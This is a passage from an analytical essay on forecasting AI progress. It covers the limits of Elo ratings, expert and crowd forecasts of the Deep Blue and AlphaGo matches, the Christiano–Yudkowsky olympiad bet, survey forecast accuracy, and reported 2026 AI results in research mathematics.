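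The top human rating can also rise. AI Impacts suggests that the record is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because players learn from them, and notes that Magnus Carlsen has called AlphaZero his hero. But Carlsen's record rating is only 31 points above Kasparov's best, equal to about seven months of progress by programs.

A larger group of players also tends to have a stronger best player, even if newcomers are no more talented on average. *Gender differences in SCRABBLE performance and associated engagement in purposeful practice activities* makes this point when discussing why the best players in some games are mostly men. In the model, ten times as many players would raise the best player's rating by roughly 140 points, and the computer would overtake that player almost three years later. This could matter over a century in which a game spreads to new countries,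 but much less over the few years around a match.

### When one rating isn't enough

Elo gives each player a single number, which assumes that results are transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. When results are intransitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, C beats A instead, and no ranking can predict every pairing correctly.

Chess has some of these cycles. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) analysed more than a billion games between humans on two websites. Cycles were most common in the middle of the rating range, around 1,300 to 1,700, and became rarer towards the top. This supports the hypothesis in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) that cycles are most common at middling levels of skill and rarer at the lowest and highest levels, like a spinning top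 that is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends. The 2020 paper tested this on nine games using computer-generated strategies.

The model should therefore work better for the champion than for ordinary players. A program might beat one club player and lose to another with the same rating, so the moment it overtakes "the average player" is less definite than in the calculation.

Results can also fail to fit the Elo formula without forming a cycle. The formula implies that the odds multiply, so if A wins 64% of games against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A should win 76% against C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows how Elo can go wrong when the odds don't multiply.

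Suppose that A wins 51% of games against both B and C, while B wins 95% against C. A is the best of the three, since it beats both the others. But if everyone plays the same number of games, Elo gives B the higher rating, because B wins far more games. A program could rise to the top of a rating list in the same way, by beating weak programs almost every time while still losing slightly more often than it wins against the previous leader.

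Bertrand and colleagues propose rating each player's consistency as well as strength. The more consistent two players are, the more reliably the stronger one wins. If a program and its human opponent together were one and a half times as consistent as usual, the program would need to gain only about 510 points on the strength scale, instead of 763, to go from a 10% to a 90% score. Its rise would look more sudden even if it improved at the same rate.

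These problems seem to be small among strong chess players. Bertrand and colleagues studied 4.7 million games by highly rated players on the website Lichess. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, they found a fully transitive pattern.

Elo ratings may be less reliable for programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of intransitive results among Go programs and shows that adding near-copies of a player can distort Elo ratings. Lists of chess engines often contain several versions of the same program. A new engine that did especially well against those versions could get a rating that overstates its strength against other programs, and this would look like a jump in ability.

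*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when results don't add up as Elo assumes, ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets, even after a very large number of games. Programs mostly play other programs, which is another reason to doubt comparisons between their ratings and people's. If 50 points a year on an engine list corresponded to only 40 against humans, going from a 10% to a 90% score would take 19 years instead of 15.

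### Elo is one choice of scale

"Steady progress" means a straight line on the Elo scale, but the same progress is an exponential curve on a scale based on the ratio of points won to points lost. Ed Felten, who wrote the Princeton CITP posts on chess progress, calls this second scale ExpElo and notes that it makes the same predictions as Elo.

On the exponential scale, a program that gains 50 Elo points a year covers a quarter of the distance from zero to the champion's level in the final year before matching the champion, and half of it in the last two years and five months. A chart on this scale would look like decades of almost no progress followed by a leap, even though it is based on the same game results as a chart showing steady Elo gains.

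Felten considers Elo the more natural scale for chess. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI progress, and the United States federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. One of his readers, Sami Liedes, objected that only the order of the players is real, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and nothing can be concluded from how fast it grows. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess but said that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images a recognition program mislabels.

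Liedes's objection is slightly overstated. Expected scores are also facts about games, and Elo is designed so that equal rating differences predict equal scores. If the model has a program passing the median player in 1980, the top 1% in 1994 and the champion in 2009, switching to a different rating scale would leave those dates unchanged and could affect only whether people call the progress steady.

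The choice of measure can change what forecasters predict. Felten expected chess ratings to level off within a few years of 2018 because programs were approaching perfect play. He cited an estimate, based on Regan's research, that a perfect player would be rated about 3,600, while the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. Ratings bunch together near such a limit, so further progress could look like stagnation when measured by Elo and rapid improvement when measured by error rate.

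### How wide is the human range?

How quickly a program crosses the human range also depends on how much skill separates ordinary people from the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* that this gap is much smaller than it looks. He thinks a scale of intelligence should start with a mouse and a chimpanzee, put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continue far beyond them, whereas people usually picture one that runs from the idiot to Einstein. His main reason is that all human brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him at a conference in 2006 that this scale seemed wrong and that Einstein belonged much further along it.

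AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that game programs took decades to cross much of the human range, whereas Yudkowsky's view suggests that a machine that reached the level of an ordinary person might pass the best person soon afterwards. Chess programs took about 40 years to go from a rating of 1,300 to 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range, and checkers programs took about 40 to go from respectable amateur to world class. Grace adds backgammon, at about two decades.

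AI Impacts also questions the argument that people with similar brains should have similar abilities. Breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a part would improve it. Harmful mutations could similarly cause large differences between people whose brains follow almost the same plan. Runners' bodies also have nearly identical designs, yet the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

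The record is strong evidence that programs took decades to cross the range of human skill in chess and Go, but weaker evidence of how wide that range is, because slow progress across a narrow range can take as long as fast progress across a wide one. Comparing the time programs spent within the range with the time they spent below it removes some of this ambiguity. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs spent 49 years within the range, but they entered it almost as soon as they could play a complete game. For Go, Grace puts the time from the first program to beginner level at 19 years at most, which is less than programs then took to reach the top of the range.

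Even that comparison doesn't quite answer Yudkowsky, because his scale includes animals that can't learn chess at all. A programmer who types in the rules gives a machine an understanding of the game that no chimpanzee has, so the early chess programs skipped most of the distance on his scale that he considers large.

AlphaGo's gains from extra hardware are weak evidence that the range of human skill is narrow, though Miles Brundage took them as a sign of this in his Future of Life Institute article. The gain of about 800 points is worth three and a half dan, about a tenth of the 38 grades between a beginner and 9 dan.

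His evidence from Atari video games is stronger. By his account, programs roughly matched humans only briefly, around 2014 and 2015, and by early 2016 their average score across the games was about six times the human level. That average depends on how the games keep score, since some let a fast, tireless player collect points almost without limit.

The forum post *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* takes the opposite view. It argues that in many activities the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world, and that in chess the best human seems closer to perfect play than to the median player. Elo ratings are consistent with this. Carlsen's record rating is about 1,250 points above the German median, and even a limit of 4,000 for engines would be only about 1,120 points above his record. However, engine and human ratings aren't fully comparable, and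 the bunching of ratings near the limit may make the gap above Carlsen look smaller than it is.

Grace gave reasons why more general AI might cross the human range faster than game programs did. She estimated that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling of hardware. From the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence, she estimated very roughly that doubling a human brain might add 300 points. At that rate, a machine that scaled as brains do would need about seven doublings to cross a 2,000-point range, while a chess program would need between 33 and 67. The estimate is fragile because small differences in brain size between people are weak evidence of what doubling a brain would do.

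Recent language models seem to be moving faster. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places groups of people on a scale that combines results from many AI tests. On technical and scientific tests, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in their own fields in 2025. The paper forecasts that they will reach top performers in October 2027. Going from average to top would then take about five years, compared with almost 29 in the chess model. Much of this difference could come from faster progress, so it doesn't show that the human range is narrower in science than in chess.

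A single scale also hides large differences between skills. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four scales because most people do very well on abstract puzzles but score close to chance on difficult science questions, while many models do the reverse. By the end of August 2026, models had passed every human group in scientific knowledge. They had only just reached the level of skilled generalists in long practical tasks, and experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. The human data are sparse, and four of the ten runs of the statistical model placed some human groups differently, which moved the dates when models were projected to pass people by months or years.

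## Forecasts of particular matches

A forecast for a scheduled match covers only weeks or months, so it depends less on the long-run rate of progress than on how strong each player will be at the match. It can be right about the winner and still badly wrong about the score. Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, many people wrote down a probability or an exact score, so anyone can compare their forecasts with the result.

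### Kasparov and Deep Blue

David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would win the 1997 rematch against Deep Blue because he doubted that IBM could have improved the computer enough in 15 months. Kasparov lost the match by one point.

Levy picked the wrong winner, but his choice was reasonable. Deep Blue's score in 1996 corresponds to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's. If it gained 50 points a year, it would have been about 60 points behind by the rematch, with an expected score of 2½ out of 6. If half the games were drawn, Deep Blue would have had an 18% chance of winning the match, a 19% chance of tying it and a 63% chance of losing.

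Deep Thought's designers had made a larger error in the other direction. They projected a rating of 3,400, which implied a score of 5.7 out of 6 against Kasparov. Deep Blue scored 2 against him in 1996, although it was slower than the machine they had planned.

### What Go players expected

Go players had already underestimated AlphaGo once. According to Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, both Fan Hui and the referee, Toby Manning, expected Fan to win the October 2015 match. AlphaGo won 5–0.

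In February 2016, CTV News reported that Lee Sedol predicted he would win 5–0 or 4–1. He had studied the October games and thought AlphaGo hadn't had enough time to improve. The report quoted him as calling the program "a few levels lower" than himself, but Youkyung Lee (2016), the Associated Press journalist, later changed this to "slightly lower" after a correction from the translator. If he thought AlphaGo was only slightly weaker, 5–0 was a bold prediction, because a player with a 60% chance of winning each game wins five in a row only 8% of the time.

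In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a Go forum thread, Kirby reports that Lee had also put his chance of winning any one game at about 80%. That implies a 33% chance of winning 5–0, a 41% chance of winning 4–1 and a 94% chance of winning the match. His predicted scores therefore followed from his estimate of the gap in strength, but that estimate was badly wrong. A player with an 80% chance in each game would win one game or none only about once in 150 matches, and Lee won one. He was less sure the day before play began, when he said that he might not win "by such a large margin" (quoted in Le Roux and Mollard, *Game over?*, 2016).

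In a press release from Google DeepMind (2016), the professionals who named a winner all chose Lee, but some hedged. Lee Changho thought DeepMind wouldn't have issued the challenge unless it saw a chance of winning. Kang Dongyoon expected AlphaGo to win some of the games. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, said Lee would win easily if AlphaGo was still at about its October level, but that he didn't know how much it had improved. AlphaGo was no longer at that level, so the result doesn't count against him.

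Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance after learning more about AlphaGo. Jonathan Schaeffer told Scientific American that he would put his money on the human. He thought AlphaGo lacked experience and might need another year or two, and pointed out that Deep Blue's victory came eight years after it started regularly beating grandmasters.

Professionals changed their minds quickly. *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (pookpooi and alphaville, 2017) collected their forecasts for the May 2017 match between AlphaGo and Ke Jie, which Ke lost 3–0. One gave Ke a 30% chance, another gave him 5% if he played at his best, and a third gave him no chance.

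### Crowds, superforecasters and bettors

Crowds on public forecasting websites did better than the professional players. In Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), 571 people made 1,224 forecasts. On 8 March, the day before the first game, the crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match. The forecast on Metaculus, a similar site, was 64%. Good Judgment Open's final forecast was 98%, but the question closed only after AlphaGo had won the first two games.

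Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of winning, and that he hadn't disagreed. When readers pointed out that the crowd figures were different, he replied that he had meant superforecasters specifically, and linked to a comment by one of them.

The superforecaster who wrote that comment on Good Judgment Open was even more pessimistic, starting at 10% and then moving to 5%. He argued that Fan had won two of his ten games against AlphaGo but would be lucky to win one in ten against Lee. He cited a professional's view that AlphaGo misjudged the changing value of stones and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Chess programs had taken nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov, and he thought five months was far too short for the same improvement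 in Go.

He gave Lee a 65–75% chance of winning 5–0. If the games were independent and Lee's strength relative to AlphaGo were known, a 70% chance of 5–0 would mean that Lee had a 93% chance of winning each game, and AlphaGo would win the match only about three times in a thousand. So the 5% chance he gave AlphaGo of winning the match must have come almost entirely from the possibility that it had improved a lot. He was right to consider how much AlphaGo had improved, but he was too confident in his answer.

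Another user asked the superforecaster why DeepMind would schedule the match for March and offer a million-dollar prize if it expected to lose, when it could have waited until April or May. He didn't want to read too much into this, and he had some reason for caution, since a million dollars was a small sum for Google and the publicity was valuable even if DeepMind lost. But only DeepMind could test the new version, so its choice of date gave outsiders evidence they couldn't get any other way.

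A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo an 8% chance of winning after perhaps an hour of thought. He said he was partly "playing the game", which may mean he made his forecast more extreme to stand out from the crowd. Two comments aren't enough to show what superforecasters as a group believed, so the 20% figure depends on Yudkowsky's memory.

Forum members also found even odds on BitBet, a bitcoin betting site where one bettor staked about $4,000 on AlphaGo. These odds are a poor measure of opinion because the site had reportedly suspended payouts and some people who favoured Lee didn't trust it with their money.

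The table scores each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which is the Brier score for a single question.

| Forecaster | AlphaGo's chance of winning the match | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open crowd, 8 March | 65% | 0.12 |
| Metaculus crowd, 8 March | 64% | 0.13 |
| Hajin Lee | 50% | 0.25 |
| BitBet odds | 50% | 0.25 |
| Second superforecaster | 8% | 0.85 |
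| Lee Sedol, from his 80% per game | 6% | 0.89 |
| First superforecaster | 5% | 0.90 |

AlphaGo's win favours the higher forecasts over the lower ones, since a 65% chance of winning is thirteen times a 5% chance, but one match can't show who is the better forecaster in general.

### Forecasting the score

Members of the Go forum mostly expected Lee to win easily. In their poll, 80 of 113 votes went to Lee, and 64 of those were for 5–0 or 4–1. Some people voted after play had begun. Before the first game, only 17 had picked AlphaGo to win.

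CutFirstThinkLater thought Lee would most likely win 4–1, but considered a 5–0 win for AlphaGo almost as likely. This forecaster argued that a close match was improbable because top humans tend to cluster near a biological limit, while a machine's strength could be anywhere, so AlphaGo was unlikely to be almost exactly as strong as Lee.

This reasoning is sound. If AlphaGo were known to be exactly as strong as Lee, the chance of a 3–2 score either way would be 62.5%. But if every probability of AlphaGo winning a given game, from 0 to 100%, seemed equally likely, all six possible scores would be equally likely too, and the chance of a 3–2 score would fall to a third. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure who will win and still be fairly confident that the match will be one-sided.

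After AlphaGo won the first two games, some forecasters erred in the other direction and overestimated it. On Metaculus' question *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters gave Lee a 25% chance, or about 9% per game if the games were independent. Lee won the fourth game. The forecasters were right that AlphaGo was stronger, but two wins were weak evidence that it was that much stronger.

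### A sound formula and an old rating

The published ratings made AlphaGo look hopeless. Silver and colleagues gave the October version a rating of 3,140, on a scale that set Fan Hui at 2,908, his rating on the website Go Ratings. Lee stood at 3,515 on the same site. With a deficit of 375 points, AlphaGo's expected score per game was

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(375/400)) ≈ 0.10

and its chance of winning at least three games out of five was

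P ≈ 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or about 1%.

A user of Good Judgment Open did the first half of this calculation at the time. He entered the two ratings in an online calculator and got a 10% chance of AlphaGo winning a single game, which he seems to have taken as its chance of winning the match. He then added five percentage points because AlphaGo would probably improve, and another ten because the crowd's forecast was 55%, ending at 25%. His mistake brought him closer to the actual outcome, because the ratings implied an even lower chance of AlphaGo winning the match.

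The formula was sound, but one of its inputs was five months old. According to CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, DeepMind's engineers accepted that the October program would have lost to Lee but said that the current one was much stronger. To make the match even, AlphaGo had to gain 75 points a month between October and March. The total of 375 points is about 1.6 dan at DeepMind's figure of 230 points per dan.

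| AlphaGo's gain since October | Rating | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,140 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 points | 3,240 | 17% | 4% |
| 200 points | 3,340 | 27% | 12% |
| 375 points | 3,515 | 50% | 50% |
| 500 points | 3,640 | 67% | 80% |
| 599 points | 3,739 | 78% | 93% |

The last row uses the March version's rating, which DeepMind published in 2017. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues rated the October version at 3,144 and the March version at 3,739. The March rating is 224 points above Lee's, which gives AlphaGo an expected score of 3.9 out of 5. It scored 4. The close agreement is partly luck, since the later rating comes from games between programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength. But with the updated rating, the same formula that had given AlphaGo a 1% chance makes it a strong favourite.

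AlphaGo's October rating was also uncertain because it depended on Fan's rating, and Fan had played few rated games against the world's best players. In early March, Kirby found that Fan was rated 3,053 and Lee 3,533. Raising AlphaGo's rating by as much as Fan's had risen would leave it 248 points behind Lee, with a 19% chance of winning each game and a 5% chance of winning the match. This match estimate is five times the earlier one, even though it assumes no improvement in the program.

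### Estimating five months of improvement

Forecasters in early 2016 could only estimate AlphaGo's current rating. Kirby started from professionals' reported view that AlphaGo would be a "scary" opponent for Lee in another two years. If AlphaGo closed the 480-point gap steadily over those two years, it would gain about 100 points in five months, which would still have left Lee a heavy favourite.

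In the same thread, seigenblues and Solomon disagreed about whether to expect even that much. Seigenblues said that Go programs had always improved in large jumps with long plateaus between them, so nobody should assume steady gains. Solomon thought AlphaGo needed only a slight boost and doubted that the ratings measured the gap between Fan and Lee reliably.

AlphaGo's own history suggested much faster progress. Charles Matthews reported that DeepMind's program was about 3 dan in early 2015, and eight months later it played Fan at 7½ to 8 dan. At that pace it would gain about three more dan, or nearly 700 points, by March. At half that pace it would gain about 340 points and come almost level with Lee. Another member, pookpooi, extrapolated similarly and concluded that AlphaGo would win 5–0 if it kept up its pace and might win 3–2 if its progress slowed. Matthews replied that extrapolation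 was "fun - not so much more". His caution was fair, because the starting point was a rumour and DeepMind might have been using different hardware by October. Still, AlphaGo's own progress was a better guide than the average progress of programs written by one or two people.

Miles Brundage published another projection the day before the match, in his article for the Future of Life Institute. In its scaling study, DeepMind had given AlphaGo two seconds a move. Brundage extended the study's trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, which he thought was closer to the conditions Lee would face, and projected a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level.

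A simple calculation roughly reproduces his figure. Going from two seconds to five minutes is a 150-fold increase, or just over seven doublings. Between 8 and 176 graphics processors, AlphaGo's published rating rose from 2,890 to 3,140, or about 56 points per doubling. At that rate, just over seven doublings would add about 400 points to the largest version's rating of 3,168, bringing it to about 3,570. Seigenblues had objected that the gains were already levelling off, because the largest version was only slightly stronger than the smaller ones. But the last step in the study, from 176 processors to 280, was only two-thirds of a doubling. It added 28 points, or 42 per doubling, so the gains had slowed but not levelled off.

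But the projection probably counts some of the thinking time twice. AlphaGo's rating on the human scale came from its ten games against Fan, in which each side could take 30 seconds a move or longer. DeepMind combined these with faster games between programs and ignored the difference in time limits. Going from 30 seconds to five minutes is only a tenfold increase, worth about 190 points. That would have put AlphaGo at around 3,330, with about an 11% chance of winning the match.

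Besides considering thinking time, Brundage expected DeepMind to have improved the algorithms, and he noted that Hassabis, who could compare the current program with October's, seemed confident. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance". His forecast was better than the 1% from the old ratings because he tried to estimate AlphaGo's strength in March, although one step in his reasoning was too generous.

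### What a short match reveals about strength

A correct forecast of the winner doesn't show that the forecaster judged the gap in strength accurately, because a short match measures that gap poorly. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, but the 95% interval for five games runs from about 160 points behind him to more than 900 ahead. Later games narrowed the possibilities. A newer version of AlphaGo won 60 out of 60 online games in January 2017, so it was very likely at least 480 points stronger than its opponents.

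Deep Blue's win left even more doubt about who was stronger. Its 3½–2½ score corresponds to a lead of

D = 400 × log10(3.5 / 2.5) ≈ 58 points

Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, an average of 0.58 points per game. The standard error, which measures how much that average would typically vary by chance, is about 0.14. The 95% interval for its true expected score is therefore roughly 0.31 to 0.86, or from 140 rating points below Kasparov to 310 above. This interval is approximate, and a stricter method for so few games would give a wider one.

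If half the games were drawn, a machine as strong as Kasparov would have won such a match outright 39% of the time, and one 100 rating points weaker would have won 9% of the time. Confirming a lead of 58 points would take about 65 games with the same share of wins, draws and losses. Kasparov still led 6½–5½ across the two matches, though IBM improved the machine after the earlier games.

In 1997, Levy placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players but did not rank it first, and he was right to be cautious. He expected another match only if the world title was at stake, and Deep Blue never played Kasparov again.

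## Forecasts of AI outside games since 2016

Most of the work people now give to AI lacks the fixed rules, champion and score of a board game. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, held from June to October 2022, shows how well experts forecast less structured subjects. The 169 participants, some of them experts in the fields covered and others superforecasters, made forecasts about artificial intelligence, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

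### Three years ahead

The clearest forecasting failure was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Language models also scored higher than most participants expected on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

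| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities would give all four together a 1 in 500 chance, and the superforecasters' would give them about 1 in 32,000. They weren't independent, because general progress in language models drove all four. The four misses are therefore closer to one mistake about the speed of that progress than to four separate mistakes. In games, by contrast, a program that played Go well was no use at poker.

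The participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They thought clean hydrogen would cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. This resembles the record in chess, although the Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited simple rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

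### A bet on the olympiad

A few months before the tournament, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They had argued in 2021 over whether AlphaGo was a real jump, and then looked for a disagreement they could test. Under the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest got a gold medal at any IMO from 2022 to 2025, within the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

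They bet credit as forecasters instead of money, and measured it in bits:

credit = log2(winner's probability of the outcome / loser's probability of the outcome)

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log2(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would earn only log2(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that result. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed it.

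The next table compares these forecasts with others from 2022. Their terms differ slightly. The market is on Manifold, a play-money site, and the table gives its price after one reader bet it down from 58%.

| Forecaster | Chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold market, soon after opening | 40% | 0.36 |
| A reader of the bet post | 30% | 0.49 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |
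| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Paul Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Everyone in the table put the chance of gold below 50%, including Yudkowsky, who won because his forecast was closer to the outcome. As with AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, a public market did better than superforecasters.

Christiano was right on a narrower question, whether an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem. He had given this only a 4% chance, and the 2025 systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth. He had raised his probability for gold because a medal can depend on luck with the easier problems, some of which can be solved mechanically. A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest thought a specialised program might have won gold on the 2015 paper without being able to solve its hardest problem.

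Christiano wrote before the bet was resolved that losing might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt arrival from 30% to 50%. But he also said the bet had little bearing on whether trends are reliable, because olympiad mathematics had almost no trend to extend. He thought it had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in crowded fields either, because few people worked on proving theorems by machine. Computer Go was in a similar position before DeepMind arrived, so the bet couldn't settle the dispute about AlphaGo that it grew out of.

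### The year before gold

Someone who revisited the question after July 2024 would have expected AI to reach gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). That month, Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, warned that the baseline was already high. AI went from four solved problems to five when it reached gold, but the change from silver to gold made the improvement look larger, much as beating a champion makes steady progress in chess look sudden.

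The methods changed more than the score between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. OpenAI's 2025 entry was a general language model that worked under the same rules as the students, but it was a research model that outsiders couldn't use. In a statement that Willison copied onto his weblog, OpenAI said it wouldn't release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

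Forecasting questions often require more than the capability itself, which complicates scoring. In early 2025, the median answer on Metaculus was April 2026 for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) and December 2025 for *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024). Neither question was about a private research model, so the July result doesn't show that either date was too late. Both medians were still close to the date of that result, and far closer than the 2022 forecasts. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* avoids this problem by using most of Metaculus's conditions but dropping the open-source requirement.

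### One year ahead

One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the values of several measures of AI at the end of 2025. Most found the survey through the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
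|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
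| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters expected large gains and mostly got the size right. They underestimated results on Cybench, partly because some didn't extend the existing trend and partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. They overestimated results on software. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the good results.

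The respondents did less well on questions about what AI would do in the world. Three questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of a danger from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but the weapons forecast was well off. Many respondents doubted that a model could give useful help to someone with only basic training.

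Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from using an old figure, as happened when people used AlphaGo's October rating to predict its March match. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, and the same growth from the December figure would have given about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall, and the rest came from growth that almost nobody expected.

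Forecasters also overcorrected in response to new information. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI's review found that before the announcement the median forecast was well below the final score, and afterwards it was somewhat above it. Its author had expected the score to pass 50%.

About a third of the respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the answer, and for revenue 58% did. These results are respectable, though each percentage is based on a single outcome. Nobody can fully score the 2026 round of the survey until the year is over.

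### The 2026 results in mathematics

Research mathematics in 2026 is the best candidate for a sudden jump in AI ability since AlphaGo. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some AI results were good enough for professional journals, but that no single result was a world-beating breakthrough. Three months later, an Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra question that, according to Fortune (2026), had been open since 1939.

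In September, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spread out, and it was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs.

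djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 in about six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for one year was four.

By the measure used for chess and Go, this discontinuity is more than 33 years, compared with probably two or three for AlphaGo. There were fewer than 32 solutions in the earlier 34 years, or less than 0.94 a year. At that rate, 32 solutions represent at least 34 years of progress, and the discontinuity is that figure minus the half-year that passed. Even if every earlier year had matched the record of four solutions, 32 would represent eight years of progress.

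But the number of solved problems can jump even when ability rises steadily. Suppose that the difficulty of the 100 problems follows a bell curve and that AI's ability rises by one standard deviation a year. When its ability is two standard deviations below the middle of the curve, AI can solve 2 of the problems. A year later it can solve 16, and a year after that, 50. It would therefore solve 14 more problems in the first year and 34 more in the second, even though its ability improved at a constant rate. AI progressed from olympiad silver to gold to publishable results to famous problems in a little over two years, which is at least as consistent with steady improvement as with a sudden change in ability.

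The number of attempts rose too. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions. With 400 problems, the same model would have produced around 37 results, and the announcement would have looked much less dramatic. OpenAI also published weeks or months of work on one day.

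Older lists of problems are a poor guide to the normal rate of solutions, because whether a problem is listed as solved depends partly on who is checking. On a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025 (Quanta Magazine, 2026). That is about 67 a year, many times the rate for the famous problems, but some of those solutions were years old and had only just been noticed.

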